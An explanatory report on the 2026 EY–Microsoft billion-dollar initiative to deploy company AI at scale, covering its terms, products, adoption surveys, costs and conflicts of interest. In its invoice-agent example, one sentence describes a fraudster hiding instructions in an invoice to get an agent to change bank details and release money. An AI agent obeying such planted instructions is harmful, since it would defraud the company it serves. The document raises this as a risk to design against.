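# The EY–Microsoft $1 billion initiative to move company AI from pilots to full deployment

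## What EY and Microsoft announced

On 21 May 2026, EY and Microsoft said they would together invest more than US$1 billion over five years to bring artificial intelligence (AI) into the everyday work of large organisations, in departments such as finance, tax and human resources. EY is one of the "Big Four" accounting and advisory networks, and Microsoft is an American software and cloud company. They want to move clients from pilots, which are small trials with few users, to enterprise-wide deployment, where AI is part of a company's normal processes across departments and countries.

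Most public information about the terms comes from a press release from EY (2026) and Microsoft's blog post *From AI pilots to enterprise impact*, both published that day. The two texts are sales material as well as announcements.

### The two organisations

EY is a network of member firms that work under one name but are separate legal entities. A manufacturer in Japan that hires EY normally signs a contract with the Japanese firm. The network's central entity, Ernst & Young Global Limited, is a UK company that serves no clients itself. The network has more than 400,000 people and can work in more than 150 countries.

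The member firms sell assurance (chiefly auditing, the independent check of a company's accounts), tax services, consulting, and strategy and transactions (advice on a company's direction and on buying, selling or merging businesses). EY brands the last of these EY-Parthenon (EY, 2025). *EY revenue hits USD $57 billion as AI demand surges* (Bacudo, 2026) breaks down the network's revenue of $57 billion for the 2026 financial year: $18.9 billion from assurance, $17.4 billion from consulting, $13.8 billion from tax and $6.8 billion from EY-Parthenon. Deloitte had reported $74.5 billion a month earlier, according to *EY global revenue hits $57bn* (Ward-Brennan, 2026).

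Because of this structure, it is not entirely clear which part of EY is promising to invest. According to a note at the foot of the release, "EY" can mean the global organisation or one or more of the member firms. The member firms also fund the headquarters. They paid it $1.8 billion in the year to 27 June 2025, less than 3.5% of their combined revenue, according to International Accounting Bulletin, which cited a Financial Times report on UK company filings.

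Microsoft's side of the deal belongs to its commercial business, which sells to organisations rather than households and whose chief executive is Judson Althoff. It sells subscriptions to Microsoft 365 (Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and other programs), computing power on Azure, security software, and business applications such as Dynamics 365, which sales teams use to keep track of customers. Companies with a Microsoft 365 subscription can also buy Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside those programs. The Next Web's *Accenture deploys Microsoft 365 Copilot to all 743,000 employees* reports that Microsoft 365 had more than 450 million business users in April 2026 and that only about 3% of them were paying the $30 a month for Copilot, which works out to roughly 13.5 million people.

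Microsoft relies heavily on other firms to sell and install its products, and EY is one of many. In July 2026, Althoff listed EY, Accenture, Capgemini, KPMG and PwC among the partners that already work with Microsoft's engineers on client projects (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Puts $2.5B Into New ‘Frontier’ Division To Accelerate Enterprise AI*).

### The terms

EY and Microsoft are jointly investing "US$1b+". EY said in its release that the investment would run for five years, while Microsoft gave the amount without a term. EY calls the programme the EY-Microsoft Value Creation Initiative on its website.

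Work begins in finance, tax, risk, human resources and supply chain. The risk department watches for threats such as fraud, bad loans or breaches of regulation. Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft and EY to Spend $1 Billion to Help Clients Adopt AI* (2026) leaves out risk, but the release includes it. The first clients are to come from financial services, industrials and energy, consumer goods and retail, government, and health care. Neither company named the countries where the programme will run. The "more than 150 countries" in the release refers to EY's whole network.

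Clients will work with a team from both companies. Microsoft supplies forward deployed engineers, who build and adapt systems inside the customer's organisation, and EY supplies consultants who know the client's industry. Microsoft wrote that these teams would stay from the first use of a system until the whole organisation had adopted it. The teams are also meant to develop AI products for particular industries, which other clients could buy. EY promised "shared governance, aligned commercial models, and accountability across both organizations", but did not say what these would mean in a contract. It also mentioned Microsoft's engineering method, "Hypervelocity Engineering", without explaining it.

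The executives described the initiative's purpose in similar terms. Janet Truncale, EY's global chair and chief executive, spoke of "rapid deployment of AI at scale". She said clients would get Microsoft's engineering together with EY's knowledge of industries and its skill in change management, the consultants' term for getting staff to work in a new way. Althoff said the initiative would help customers "move beyond pilots to enterprise execution", and he cited EY's own use of the technology as a reason to trust it. Errol Gardner, who heads EY's consulting business worldwide, spoke most directly about money, telling Bloomberg Tax that large-scale projects are where clients can "really receive a return on investment".

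Althoff bases his argument on EY's role as "Client Zero" (Microsoft says "Customer Zero"), meaning that EY uses the products first and then helps others adopt them. Both companies backed the announcement with gains that EY reports from its own Copilot users and from its finance, audit and tax work. Microsoft wants clients to become what it calls a "Frontier Firm", in which AI is "embedded across the enterprise, not layered on top".

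### The products in plain words

The two texts name several Microsoft products that newcomers can easily confuse. The example of an office that pays a company's suppliers can illustrate most of them.

Copilot is the assistant. A clerk opens a chain of forty emails with a supplier about a late delivery and asks Copilot to summarize it and then draft a reply. The clerk starts each step and decides whether to send the reply.

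An AI agent does more of the job by itself. It is software in which an AI model carries out a task in several steps, using other programs and data. To check a purchase order, for example, an agent might fetch the order from one system and the invoice from another, compare the amounts, and pass any mismatch to a person. EY's finance team built an agent for this sort of work, a "purchase order analyzer", because the job involved several systems and people, according to Microsoft's *EY harnesses agentic AI via Copilot to empower employees, elevate client success* (2025).

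Copilot Studio is a tool for making such agents with little programming. The builder describes in ordinary language what the agent should do and connects it to the files or systems it needs. Microsoft gives the example of Edwina Fitzmaurice, an innovation executive at EY, who made one agent to edit her writing and two others, a sceptic and an advocate, to argue with her while she works out a position.

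Power Platform is a set of tools for building business apps and automated workflows, again with little code. A basic workflow follows fixed rules and needs no AI model. For example, it can send any invoice above $10,000 to the head of department and release it for payment once it is approved. Workflows and agents combine well because a workflow can pass difficult cases to an agent. EY said it had rebuilt its finance operations this way, using Power Platform for the processes and Copilot Studio for the agents.

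Foundry is for professional developers, who use it to choose an AI model, connect it to company data, test the result and run it as an application. The company's programmers might use it to build a program for the payments office that reads scanned invoices in a dozen languages and enters the amounts in the payment system.

Fabric manages the underlying data. Suppose the company has bought two competitors and now holds its supplier records in three places, with the same supplier spelled three ways. Staff can use Fabric to combine and clean the records so that reports and agents use one list. When EY added AI agents to EY Canvas, the software its auditors use, it connected them to Azure, Foundry and Fabric.

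EY is using Microsoft 365 E7, a subscription also called the Frontier Suite, to extend Copilot to its whole staff.

### The alliance before 2026

EY and Microsoft had together invested heavily in digital and cloud technology since 2015, according to EY's guide for prospective Copilot customers (EY, 2025). In March 2023 they piloted a chatbot that answers employees' questions about their pay. Six months later EY launched EY.ai, a collection of AI tools and services, and put its investment at US$1.4 billion (EY, 2023).

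That figure was money EY had already invested, not a pledge of future spending. Part of it went into adding AI to EY Fabric, EY's own technology platform, which 60,000 clients were using at the time and which is unrelated to Microsoft Fabric. Another part helped to buy technology businesses. Microsoft contributed early access, through Azure, to OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4. EY also tested its own AI model, EYQ, with 4,200 technology staff before offering it more widely. In the same announcement, EY named Dell, IBM, SAP, ServiceNow, Thomson Reuters and UiPath as partners, so Microsoft was already one of several. The 2026 pledge differs because it covers future spending and Microsoft shares it.

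EY then became a large buyer of Microsoft's AI. In June 2024 EY (2024) announced that it would give Dynamics 365 Sales, with Copilot for sales staff, to an expected 100,000 people, which would make it one of Microsoft's largest customers. That year it also began a trial of the general Copilot in its global tax practice, then extended it to other service lines. By August 2025 EY had 150,000 Copilot seats. Bacudo reported that it held 203,000 licences at the end of its 2026 financial year and 381,000 by October 2026. Within five months of the May announcement, EY had nearly all the licences needed to equip the promised total of more than 400,000 people.

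Shortly before the initiative, on 7 April 2026, EY announced a global roll-out of agents across 160,000 audit engagements, with tools it had integrated with Microsoft technology (EY, 2026).

The alliance had also served outside clients. EY advertises joint projects with the brewer Asahi on its trade promotions, the retailer Canadian Tire on customer data, and Bayer's crop science business on a language model for agronomy. EY also lists Microsoft as a client, which it helps with compliance. The companies are therefore each other's customers as well as partners, so their praise for each other's results may not be impartial.

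The department-by-department approach also predated the May 2026 announcement. An earlier programme, which EY calls the High-value Intersections Initiative, included "function-led transformations" with AI and a promise to connect applications across a company's business lines. The announcement added joint funding, a multi-year timeframe, and a standing role for Microsoft's engineers in the teams.

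### What the companies did not disclose

The announcement is short of the details that an investor or a client would need to judge its size. Neither the release nor Microsoft's post contains any of the following:

- Each side's share. "Jointly investing" fits an equal split, and it fits nine parts to one just as well.
- The form of the investment. It could be cash, software, training or the working hours of people whom the companies already employ. Nor did they state how much of the sum is additional to spending they had planned anyway.
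- Which EY entities will pay, whether the global body, a few large member firms or all of them.
- The number of Microsoft engineers and EY consultants, and whether they will work on the initiative full time.
- Targets. There is no figure for clients, projects, revenue or systems in use, for any of the five years.
- How the companies will measure success. Both promise "measurable" results for clients, but they name no measure, no starting point for comparison and no outside party to check the outcome.
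- Prices, and whether either side has agreed to any exclusivity. EY had 119 active alliances and similar relationships by October 2026, according to Bacudo.

EY highlighted the initiative again that month when it published its annual results. Bacudo's account of the results gives figures for Copilot licences, hours of AI training and growth in revenue from AI services, but none for clients signed or money spent under the agreement with Microsoft.

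## Why company AI projects stall after the pilot

EY and Microsoft based their initiative on the view that companies have decided to invest in AI but struggle to make it part of daily work. Microsoft wrote in its announcement, "the barrier is no longer experimentation. It's execution." Microsoft has a commercial interest in this view because it sells help with execution, but the view may still be right. Surveys suggest that most large companies have decided to invest, although many smaller ones have not. It is harder to establish whether execution is holding back the companies that do invest, because pilots can also end for reasons that engineers can't fix.

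### How many companies use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 24.6% said yes in the round covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025. The rate is higher among larger firms, averaging 40.7% over the six latest rounds for those with at least 250 employees, according to Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Census figures from before November 2025 are much lower, partly because the Bureau then asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", so a factory that used a chatbot only in its accounts office could truthfully have answered no.

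Most businesses are small, so the share of firms that use AI understates the share of people who work at such firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI last winter, and that those firms employed 32% of workers.

Other measures are much higher. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of US businesses in data from the corporate card company Ramp paid for an AI product in September 2026, though a single subscription is enough to count. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), from the consulting firm McKinsey, which sells AI projects, found that nearly nine in ten respondents worked for organisations that regularly use AI in at least one function. More than a third of the 1,719 respondents came from organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue. Of these, 54% said their organisation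 was scaling AI across the enterprise, compared with a third of respondents from smaller organisations.

Microsoft's description therefore fits large companies, the kind EY mostly wants as clients, better than it fits business in general. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 finance chiefs and other senior financial executives around the end of 2025. More than 40% of their companies had invested nothing in AI that year. When asked why, 42% said the technology was too immature and 36% said their staff had no training in it. The median company planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, so it is unlikely to have a stalled programme that needs a team of outside engineers.

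### From a good demonstration to a working payments office

A hypothetical manufacturer that tests an AI agent for checking invoices shows what can go wrong between a pilot and full deployment. The company receives 20,000 invoices a month. In the pilot, three clerks try the agent on 500 invoices a month from twenty regular suppliers. The agent checks each invoice against the purchase order and the delivery record, and a clerk deals with any mismatch. After three months, the clerks like the agent, and the finance director wants it in every office.

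The company runs into data problems almost at once. Before the pilot, someone cleaned up the records of those twenty suppliers by hand. The company has thousands more suppliers, and their records contain duplicates and conflicting payment terms. The agreed prices may be in a contract attached to an old email, with a later amendment on someone's laptop. Software can find likely duplicates, but a person who remembers the deal often has to confirm which price is right.

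In the pilot, the agent ran under a manager's account and could open everything the manager could. With the same access across the company, it would let a clerk find out what the firm pays its lawyers to negotiate a redundancy. The agent needs its own permissions, narrow enough to protect such files and broad enough to let it do its job. In payment offices, whoever can change a supplier's bank details should not also be able to release money to that supplier. If the agent has both powers, a fraudster might get it to use them by hiding instructions in the text of an invoice.

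Old systems also make full deployment harder. During the pilot, an employee exported the purchase orders to a spreadsheet each morning. Nobody can do that for 20,000 invoices in six countries, so programmers have to connect the agent to the order system. If that system dates from the 1990s and updates its delivery records overnight, an invoice that arrives on the same day as the goods will look like a bill for something the company never received. The agent will flag it, and a clerk will spend ten minutes confirming that the goods arrived.

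Unusual invoices were scarce in the pilot because the clerks had picked regular suppliers. The full stream includes part deliveries, credit notes, foreign taxes, and bills from suppliers that recently changed their names. Small error rates also add up over a task with several steps. If an agent gets each of five steps right 98% of the time, and errors are independent, it handles 0.98⁵ of invoices correctly, or about 90%. That leaves about 48 mistakes a month on 500 invoices, which three experienced clerks can catch, but about 1,900 on 20,000 invoices.

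The company will respond by having people approve each invoice, which its rules may require anyway. This protects the accounts but reduces the savings. If a clerk needs five minutes to check an invoice unaided and four to check and approve the agent's work, the agent saves one minute per invoice, or about 330 hours a month. Letting the agent clear every invoice alone would save nearly 1,700 hours. Most of the benefit therefore depends on a decision about risk, namely below what amount and for which suppliers the company will pay without a human check.

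Even an accurate agent may change little if everyone's job stays the same. If each clerk gains an hour a day and spends it on email, the company still pays its suppliers on the same date and employs the same number of people. To save money with the spare hours, managers might give the clerks the supplier disputes that an outside firm now handles, or stop replacing clerks who leave. In a survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% credited it with any effect on their organisation's operating profit. The roughly 6% who reported large effects were more likely to have redesigned their processes around AI. This correlation may not be causal, because well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and making profits.

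Finally, companies that run agents usually pay for the amount of text the AI model processes, so costs rise with use, unlike a fixed licence fee. At 40 cents an invoice, the pilot costs $200 a month and the full system $8,000. The actual cost could be higher, since difficult invoices make the agent read longer contracts and try again. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said running costs had limited their use of AI. However, prices are falling. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year.

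All of these except the running costs are problems of organisation and engineering, and EY and Microsoft offer their joint teams as the remedy.

### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, provides the best firm-level evidence on results. It reports a survey that put the same questions to nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Most respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. The Atlanta Fed and the Bank of England, which run the American and British panels, recruit participants by telephone and do not pay them, which helps keep out the impostors who turn up in paid online surveys.

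The executives estimated how AI had affected employment and productivity at their own firms over the past three years, choosing from five answers ranging from a rise of more than 5% to a fall of more than 5%. Over 90% reported no effect on employment, and 89% reported none on productivity. (The February abstract said "over 80%"; Yotzov and colleagues revised the paper in March.) The researchers gave each answer a numerical value and estimated an average productivity gain of 0.29% over the three years.

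Similarly, 95.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau last winter that AI had not changed their headcount in the previous six months (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*).

The 89% is not a failure rate. Only 69% of the firms used AI, and the others could hardly have gained from it. If every firm that reported an effect used AI, about one user in six saw some change (11 divided by 69). Yotzov and colleagues also defined productivity as sales per employee. If our manufacturer's clerks had halved their time on invoices but its sales and staff had stayed the same, its finance chief could correctly have answered "no impact". The survey also did not ask about pilots, so a firm with a stalled trial would have given the same answer as a firm that had deployed AI everywhere for no gain.

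Finance chiefs surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues said that AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% on average in 2025. The researchers calculated smaller gains from the same executives' answers about revenue and employment, ranging from roughly 0.4% in manufacturing and construction to 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services. They think the difference probably reflects improvements in quality and output that had not yet increased sales.

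McKinsey's figures fit Microsoft's diagnosis least well. The share of respondents whose organisations were scaling AI rose from 38% to 44% in a year, so more companies were getting past the pilot, but the share reporting any effect on profit did not change. Profits may follow later, but if moving from pilot to deployment were the main obstacle to a return, one would expect that share to have risen at least a little.

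### Explanations other than poor execution

Some pilots should end. If wrong invoices cost our manufacturer $50,000 a year and its clerks are not overworked, an agent that costs $200,000 to build and connect is a bad purchase, even if the engineers build it well. A cheap pilot that shows this saves the company money. Surveys should not count every abandoned trial as a failure, because companies run trials to find out which projects are worth building.

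Others failed because the models were not good enough, which was the most common reason the non-investors gave Baslandze and colleagues. If the invoice agent's accuracy rises from 98% to 99.8% per step, it gets 99% of invoices right instead of 90%, even if the company's data and management stay the same. Mistakes fall from 1,900 a month to about 200. Carollo and colleagues cite evidence that new models can complete increasingly long software tasks. A company that gave up in early 2025 might do better by repeating the trial with a current model than by hiring consultants to find out what it did wrong. Even with a better model, the company would still have to determine which of three supplier records is correct and give the agent permission to see a contract.

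The benefits of major technologies also tend to arrive after a delay. In June, Rinehart (2026) gave the US Senate's banking committee the example of electricity. Factories had been built around a large central engine that drove the machines through belts. Electric power made a different kind of factory possible, but owners had to redesign the building and the work in it. Computers were also slow to raise productivity. In the 1980s, the Nobel-winning economist Robert Solow joked that one could see them everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth accelerated in the following decade.

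Economists call the pattern a J-curve: productivity dips while firms invest in learning and reorganising, then rises. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, thinks some companies are in the dip. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that he said in July that some firms had hired many people to work out how to use AI and had seen no results so far. He added that most were not yet using it at scale, and that perhaps 10% had worked out how to use it and had gained a lot.

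Estimates for the whole economy are consistent with that picture, but they don't prove it. In February a Stanford AI expert argued that American productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the payoff from AI had begun (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Carollo and colleagues attribute the recent pickup in productivity growth mostly to causes that predate generative AI. By November, Furman (2026) believed that AI was starting to raise productivity a little, but in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* he called the signs "debatable and not large".

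The delay and the execution problem overlap, because executing the change meant redesigning the factory, but the difference affects what a client should pay for. Outside help may shorten a delay that comes from not knowing how to reorganise the payments office. It can do much less for a company that is waiting for better models or for a planned replacement of its order system. Large firms seem prepared to wait. PYMNTS's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* (2026) reports that they are raising their AI spending despite a payback period of five to six years.

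### The "95%" claim and the case for outside partners

Much of the talk about stalled pilots goes back to *The GenAI Divide*, a report published in summer 2025 by MIT NANDA, a research initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its executive summary said that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" on generative AI. The researchers interviewed 150 leaders, surveyed 350 employees and looked at 300 public AI deployments, according to Fortune (2025). That is a small sample for a claim about companies in general, and the report predates the models and surveys of 2026.

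The definition of success was also demanding. Fortune described the successful 5% of pilots as those that achieved "rapid revenue acceleration". An invoice-checking agent could save a company a good deal of money and still fall outside the 5%, because it doesn't bring in revenue.

The marketing news site PPC Land quotes the report's figures for AI systems built for business use: 60% of organisations had evaluated one, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into production. So one in four organisations that reached a pilot went on to production. That rate is still poor, but it is far better than the popular claim that 95% of pilots fail would suggest. The 95% includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot.

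Deloitte's 2026 survey of more than 3,000 executives has also been reported inconsistently. The News International's headline, *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026), gives the 25% figure as a share of pilots, while Blake's *Enterprise GenAI Pilots Fail to Move P&L 95% of the Time* (2026) gives it as a share of organisations.

The NANDA researchers thought company budgets favoured visible functions over the back office, where returns were often higher. The Law Gazette quotes them naming operations and finance as neglected areas. It also retells their story of a corporate lawyer who preferred a $20-a-month chatbot to the $50,000 contract-analysis tool her employer had installed. Her case looks more like a bad purchase than a failure of execution, since the company had already installed the tool.

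The most helpful finding for EY and Microsoft was that projects with external partners succeeded twice as often as those that companies built themselves. The comparison cannot show that hiring a partner doubles the chance of success, because companies choose whether to hire one, and those that do may differ from the rest.

AI projects done with a partner can succeed twice as often as in-house projects even if the partners make no difference. Suppose 200 companies want an invoice-checking agent. Half have clean data, and 70% of those will succeed whoever does the work. The other half have messy data, and 20% of those will succeed, again whoever does the work. If 80 of the clean-data companies hire a partner, perhaps because they have bigger budgets and better managers, but only 20 of the messy-data companies do, the partnered projects will produce 56 successes from the first group and 4 from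 the second, a rate of 60%. The in-house projects will produce 14 and 16, a rate of 30%.

Selection could also bias a raw comparison against consultants, if companies call them in mainly for their worst problems. To find out what partners add, researchers would need to compare projects with similar data, budgets and difficulty, or assign the partners at random. They would also have to separate kinds of partner, because the NANDA report's category of "builders" covers startups, software vendors and consultancies. Buying a finished tool from a startup is very different from having EY's consultants and Microsoft's engineers on site for a year.

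Building in-house has also become easier since the NANDA team's research in the first half of 2025. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because its own staff could build it with AI coding agents.

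## Where the billion dollars goes and who earns from it

Paul Clark, who runs EY's alliance with Microsoft worldwide, said in an email that the money would support pioneering AI projects at clients and "capability building", according to OODA Loop's *Microsoft, EY to spend $1 billion on helping customers buy agentic AI*. He said clients could draw on these resources as they needed them, and that EY was building its own group of forward deployed engineers with training from Microsoft. Part of the investment therefore probably goes to training EY's staff and part to early client projects, but Clark's reported remarks don't give an amount for either.

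### What can count as investment

A billion-dollar investment is harder to trace in a joint programme between a consulting firm and a software company than in a factory, where most of the money leaves the company to pay for land, buildings and machines. EY and Microsoft can both contribute resources they already have. EY can assign consultants to the work and train them, while Microsoft can lend engineers and give clients credits for free use of Azure. Either company can also charge less than usual for an early project and count the discount toward its investment.

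The total depends heavily on how the companies value their contributions, and neither has published its method. Suppose EY puts ten consultants on a bank's first AI project for 500 hours each and charges $150 an hour, half its usual rate. It gives up $750,000 in fees and could record that amount as an investment. But if each hour costs EY $120 in pay and overheads, it spends $600,000 on the project, receives $750,000 from the bank and makes a profit of $150,000. Similarly, if Microsoft gives the bank credits worth $200,000 at list price, they cost Microsoft less than that to supply, and the bank starts paying when they run out.

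Some of the spending would also have happened anyway. Clark said in a podcast from Source Global Research, a firm that studies the consulting industry, that the two companies had worked together for nine months to a year before announcing the initiative. In that time they learned each other's terminology and worked out which specialists a project needs at each stage. Many of the people who did this work were presumably already on the payroll. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent publication for Microsoft's customers, similarly questioned whether the $2.5 billion budget of Microsoft Frontier Company, the engineering division Microsoft launched in July, is new money or recommitted consulting funds.

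EY has other investments of similar size. *EY US introduces Assurance Forward Deployed Engineers* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes a $1 billion investment in talent and technology by the US firm alone. *EY GDS opens client experience centre in India in $1.4bn AI push* (Umesh, 2026) links a new centre in Bengaluru to what appears to be the $1.4 billion that EY announced in 2023. Spending on a course in Microsoft's tools for an American consultant could fall under more than one of these investments, so adding the totals may count it twice.

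### How large the sum is

Spread evenly, $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year. If an experienced engineer costs $400,000 a year, including benefits, travel and management, the whole amount would pay for 500 engineers. In teams of five, spending six months with each client, they could serve 200 clients a year. This would be a substantial programme, but spread thinly across a network that works in more than 150 countries.

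The sum is small for the two companies. EY reported revenue of $53.2 billion for its 2025 financial year, and revenue rose to $57 billion in 2026. Bramwell (2026), in *EY Global Revenue Grows to $57 Billion in FY 2026*, puts the growth at 7% in dollars. EY's own headline, carried by Targeted News Service, gives 4.7%, which seems to exclude changes in exchange rates. One year of the joint investment equals 0.35% of EY's 2026 revenue, and EY's share would be half of that if the partners split the cost equally. According to Ward-Brennan, EY spent $448 million on training and development in 2026, more than twice the annual joint investment.

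*Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) reports that Microsoft took in $92.3 billion in the quarter to September 2026. That is about $1 billion a day, so the whole five-year programme, including EY's share, equals about one day of Microsoft's sales. The company also expects capital spending of $170 billion for the year, mostly on data centres. The annual joint investment is 0.12% of that, or about ten hours of capital spending. Engineers and data centres are different kinds of cost, but a very small increase in the use of those data centres could justify Microsoft's share.

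### What EY pays Microsoft

EY is also Microsoft's customer, and its own subscriptions could cost more than the joint investment. Microsoft's blog gives the list price of Microsoft 365 E7 as $99 per user per month (carolinestanford, 2026, *Microsoft 365 E7 and Agent 365 are now generally available*). The subscription combines four products: E5, the previous top version of Microsoft 365, with its security tools; Copilot; the Entra Suite, which controls who can log in to what; and Agent 365, which keeps track of a company's AI agents. Bought separately, they would cost about $117, according to Office Watch, so the bundle saves about $18, or 15%.

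EY had 406,209 people in June 2025, according to Scottish Financial News' *Tax and AI consulting drive 4% revenue growth at EY*. At the list price of $99 per person per month, covering 400,000 people would cost about $475 million a year.

| Price per user per month | Cost per year | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| $99 (list price) | $475 million | $2.38 billion |
| $84.15 (15% discount) | $404 million | $2.02 billion |
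| $41.67 (58% discount) | $200 million | $1 billion |

The 15% is an introductory discount Microsoft offered to buyers of 100 or more seats. Even with it, EY would pay Microsoft about twice the minimum joint investment over the five years. EY would need 58% off the list price to bring the bill down to $1 billion. Neither company has disclosed what EY pays. A customer with 400,000 users can bargain hard, especially when Microsoft uses its experience in advertising. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported in March that Microsoft had been discounting Copilot for some customers.

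These totals also overstate what Microsoft gains from the upgrade, since EY's staff needed Word and Outlook before E7 existed. Without E7, EY might have paid $60 a month per employee for E5, the list price since July. It might also have paid $30 a month for each of 203,000 Copilot licences, the number Bacudo reported for the end of EY's 2026 financial year. Together these would cost $361 million a year, and E7 would add $114 million a year, or about $570 million over five years. On these assumptions, Microsoft's extra revenue from EY alone would be slightly more than half of the joint investment, although Microsoft would also have to pay to run the AI.

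EY has not said whether its own subscriptions count towards its share. Its release describes an initiative for clients, which suggests that they don't. If they did, EY could meet much of its commitment by buying software it had already decided to buy.

### Why Microsoft would pay for engineers

Only about 3% of Microsoft's business users had Copilot in the spring, leaving hundreds of millions to win over. Sales have since picked up. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that by October E7 had "millions" of paid seats and that the number of customers with more than 50,000 Copilot seats had grown more than eightfold in a year. Daily users had grown more than fivefold. Microsoft had 470 million paid Microsoft 365 seats by then, as Redmond notes, but it did not give a new total for Copilot users, so outsiders can't work out how far the share has risen from 3%.

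The discounts on Copilot had not increased sales much by March, according to Directions on Microsoft. An engineer who builds something that a client's staff use every day may increase them more. Suppose the manufacturer with the invoice-checking agent has 3,000 office staff on E5, and Microsoft spends $1 million to lend it five engineers for six months. If the company then moves those staff to E7 at list price, it pays an extra $39 per person per month, or $1.4 million a year. The extra revenue would cover Microsoft's spending on the engineers in about nine months, and the subscription would continue after they leave.

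Microsoft can also earn more from agents because it charges for some of their work by use. *M365 E7 to Launch May 1 for $99 Per User Per Month* (Foley, 2026) reports that in March Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted that pricing would settle on "subscriptions with some limits of usage plus a meter". By October, the number of Copilot customers using the meter had grown by more than 75% in a quarter, according to Millward. Microsoft said it would bring products including Azure, Foundry and Fabric to the EY initiative, and a client that builds its agents with them becomes a regular buyer of cloud services.

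*Forward-deployed Engineers*, by the technology research firm TBR, observes that suppliers are sending in engineers at a time when many customers are inclined to cap their AI use. An engineer's design can greatly affect the customer's bill. For example, an agent that reads the full supplier contract for every invoice uses far more computing than one that looks up the agreed price in a table. Nadella says he does not want customers to overbuy, and a client that feels cheated may cancel its subscription. Still, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, named the Frontier Company's engineers as one way to teach customers about licences and metered pricing, so the engineering work is also part of the sales effort.

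### How EY charges

EY earns its return mainly through fees. If its share of the investment is $100 million a year and it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue, it needs $500 million of extra work a year to break even. That is about 3% of its 2026 consulting revenue. EY's sales of AI services grew by nearly 50% that year, according to Ward-Brennan, after 30% growth in AI-related revenue the year before, so the target looks reachable. But some of that work would have come to EY without the initiative.

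EY, one of about 500,000 Microsoft partners, is also competing for work from other companies' Microsoft projects. Business Chief's *Inside Microsoft's AI Cloud Partner Programme Update* cites a projection by the research firm Omdia that Microsoft's online marketplace could be a $300 billion opportunity for partners' services by 2030.

Consultants can charge by the hour, agree a fixed price, or tie their fee to the result. Suppose EY expects the manufacturer's invoice project to take 5,000 hours and charges $200 an hour, for a total of $1 million. If EY's own AI tools cut the work to 3,000 hours, the bill falls to $600,000. Hourly billing is therefore awkward for a firm that sells AI as a way to save time, because the firm loses revenue by working faster.

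With a fixed price of $1 million, EY keeps the savings from the shorter project, but it also bears the cost if the supplier records are a mess and the work takes 8,000 hours. A sensible consultant will either raise the price to account for that risk or define the project so narrowly that cleaning up the records counts as extra work.

Under an outcome-based contract, EY might take 30% of the savings in the first two years. If the manufacturer saves $2 million a year, EY earns $1.2 million over that period, but it earns nothing if there are no savings. The two sides must first agree on what handling an invoice costs now. They also need to decide what happens if a recession halves the number of invoices, or if EY delivers a good agent but the manufacturer's managers never change the clerks' jobs.

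Clark told Source Global Research that EY would like to do more outcome-based work but that it was still "quite a challenging conversation" with clients' procurement processes. He attributed this to purchasing departments still working out what was possible, not to unwillingness. These departments compare bids by price and need a figure for next year's budget, but an outcome-based fee has no final price until the savings are known. Independence rules also restrict such fees when EY audits the client.

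If only EY's fee depended on outcomes, Microsoft's income would not change. The manufacturer would still owe Microsoft its subscription and metered charges even if the agent saved nothing. EY has promised "aligned commercial models", and the most useful version for a client would make some of Microsoft's income depend on the result too. Neither company has said it will do this.

### The conflict of interest

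A company that hires a consultant to help choose software expects an honest comparison of suppliers. EY has a joint investment with Microsoft, has trained its staff on Microsoft's products and does paid work for Microsoft. If a manufacturer would do best with Google's software, the joint investment earns nothing from that client. If the manufacturer needs only a $20,000 repair to its old order system, the investment still earns nothing and EY also loses most of its fee.

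Consultants' advice can favor Microsoft even if everyone is honest. A consultant who has spent two years building agents in Copilot Studio knows what it does well, but may know the alternatives mainly from their marketing material.

Clark wants the joint team to get involved earlier than consultants and suppliers usually do. He says that older alliances sold a product together and then the consultant installed it, and that clients have come to find them "a bit samey". The new team would start with the client's business problem instead of a licence renewal or a wish to sell more cloud use. This would improve on much software selling, but it could make the conflict worse, because a careful buyer defines its problem before comparing suppliers, and here one of those suppliers would be helping to define it.

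EY replies that clients benefit because it and Microsoft have already tested their combined offering. Clark described a chief executive who had an excellent deal with a large cloud company, including technical support, but whose staff were struggling to reimagine their work. A client in that position has to find a consultant, introduce it to the supplier and pay while the two learn to work together. EY and Microsoft say they have already learned to do this, and EY has used many of the products itself. Clark says early clients feel better supported, but he is not a neutral source.

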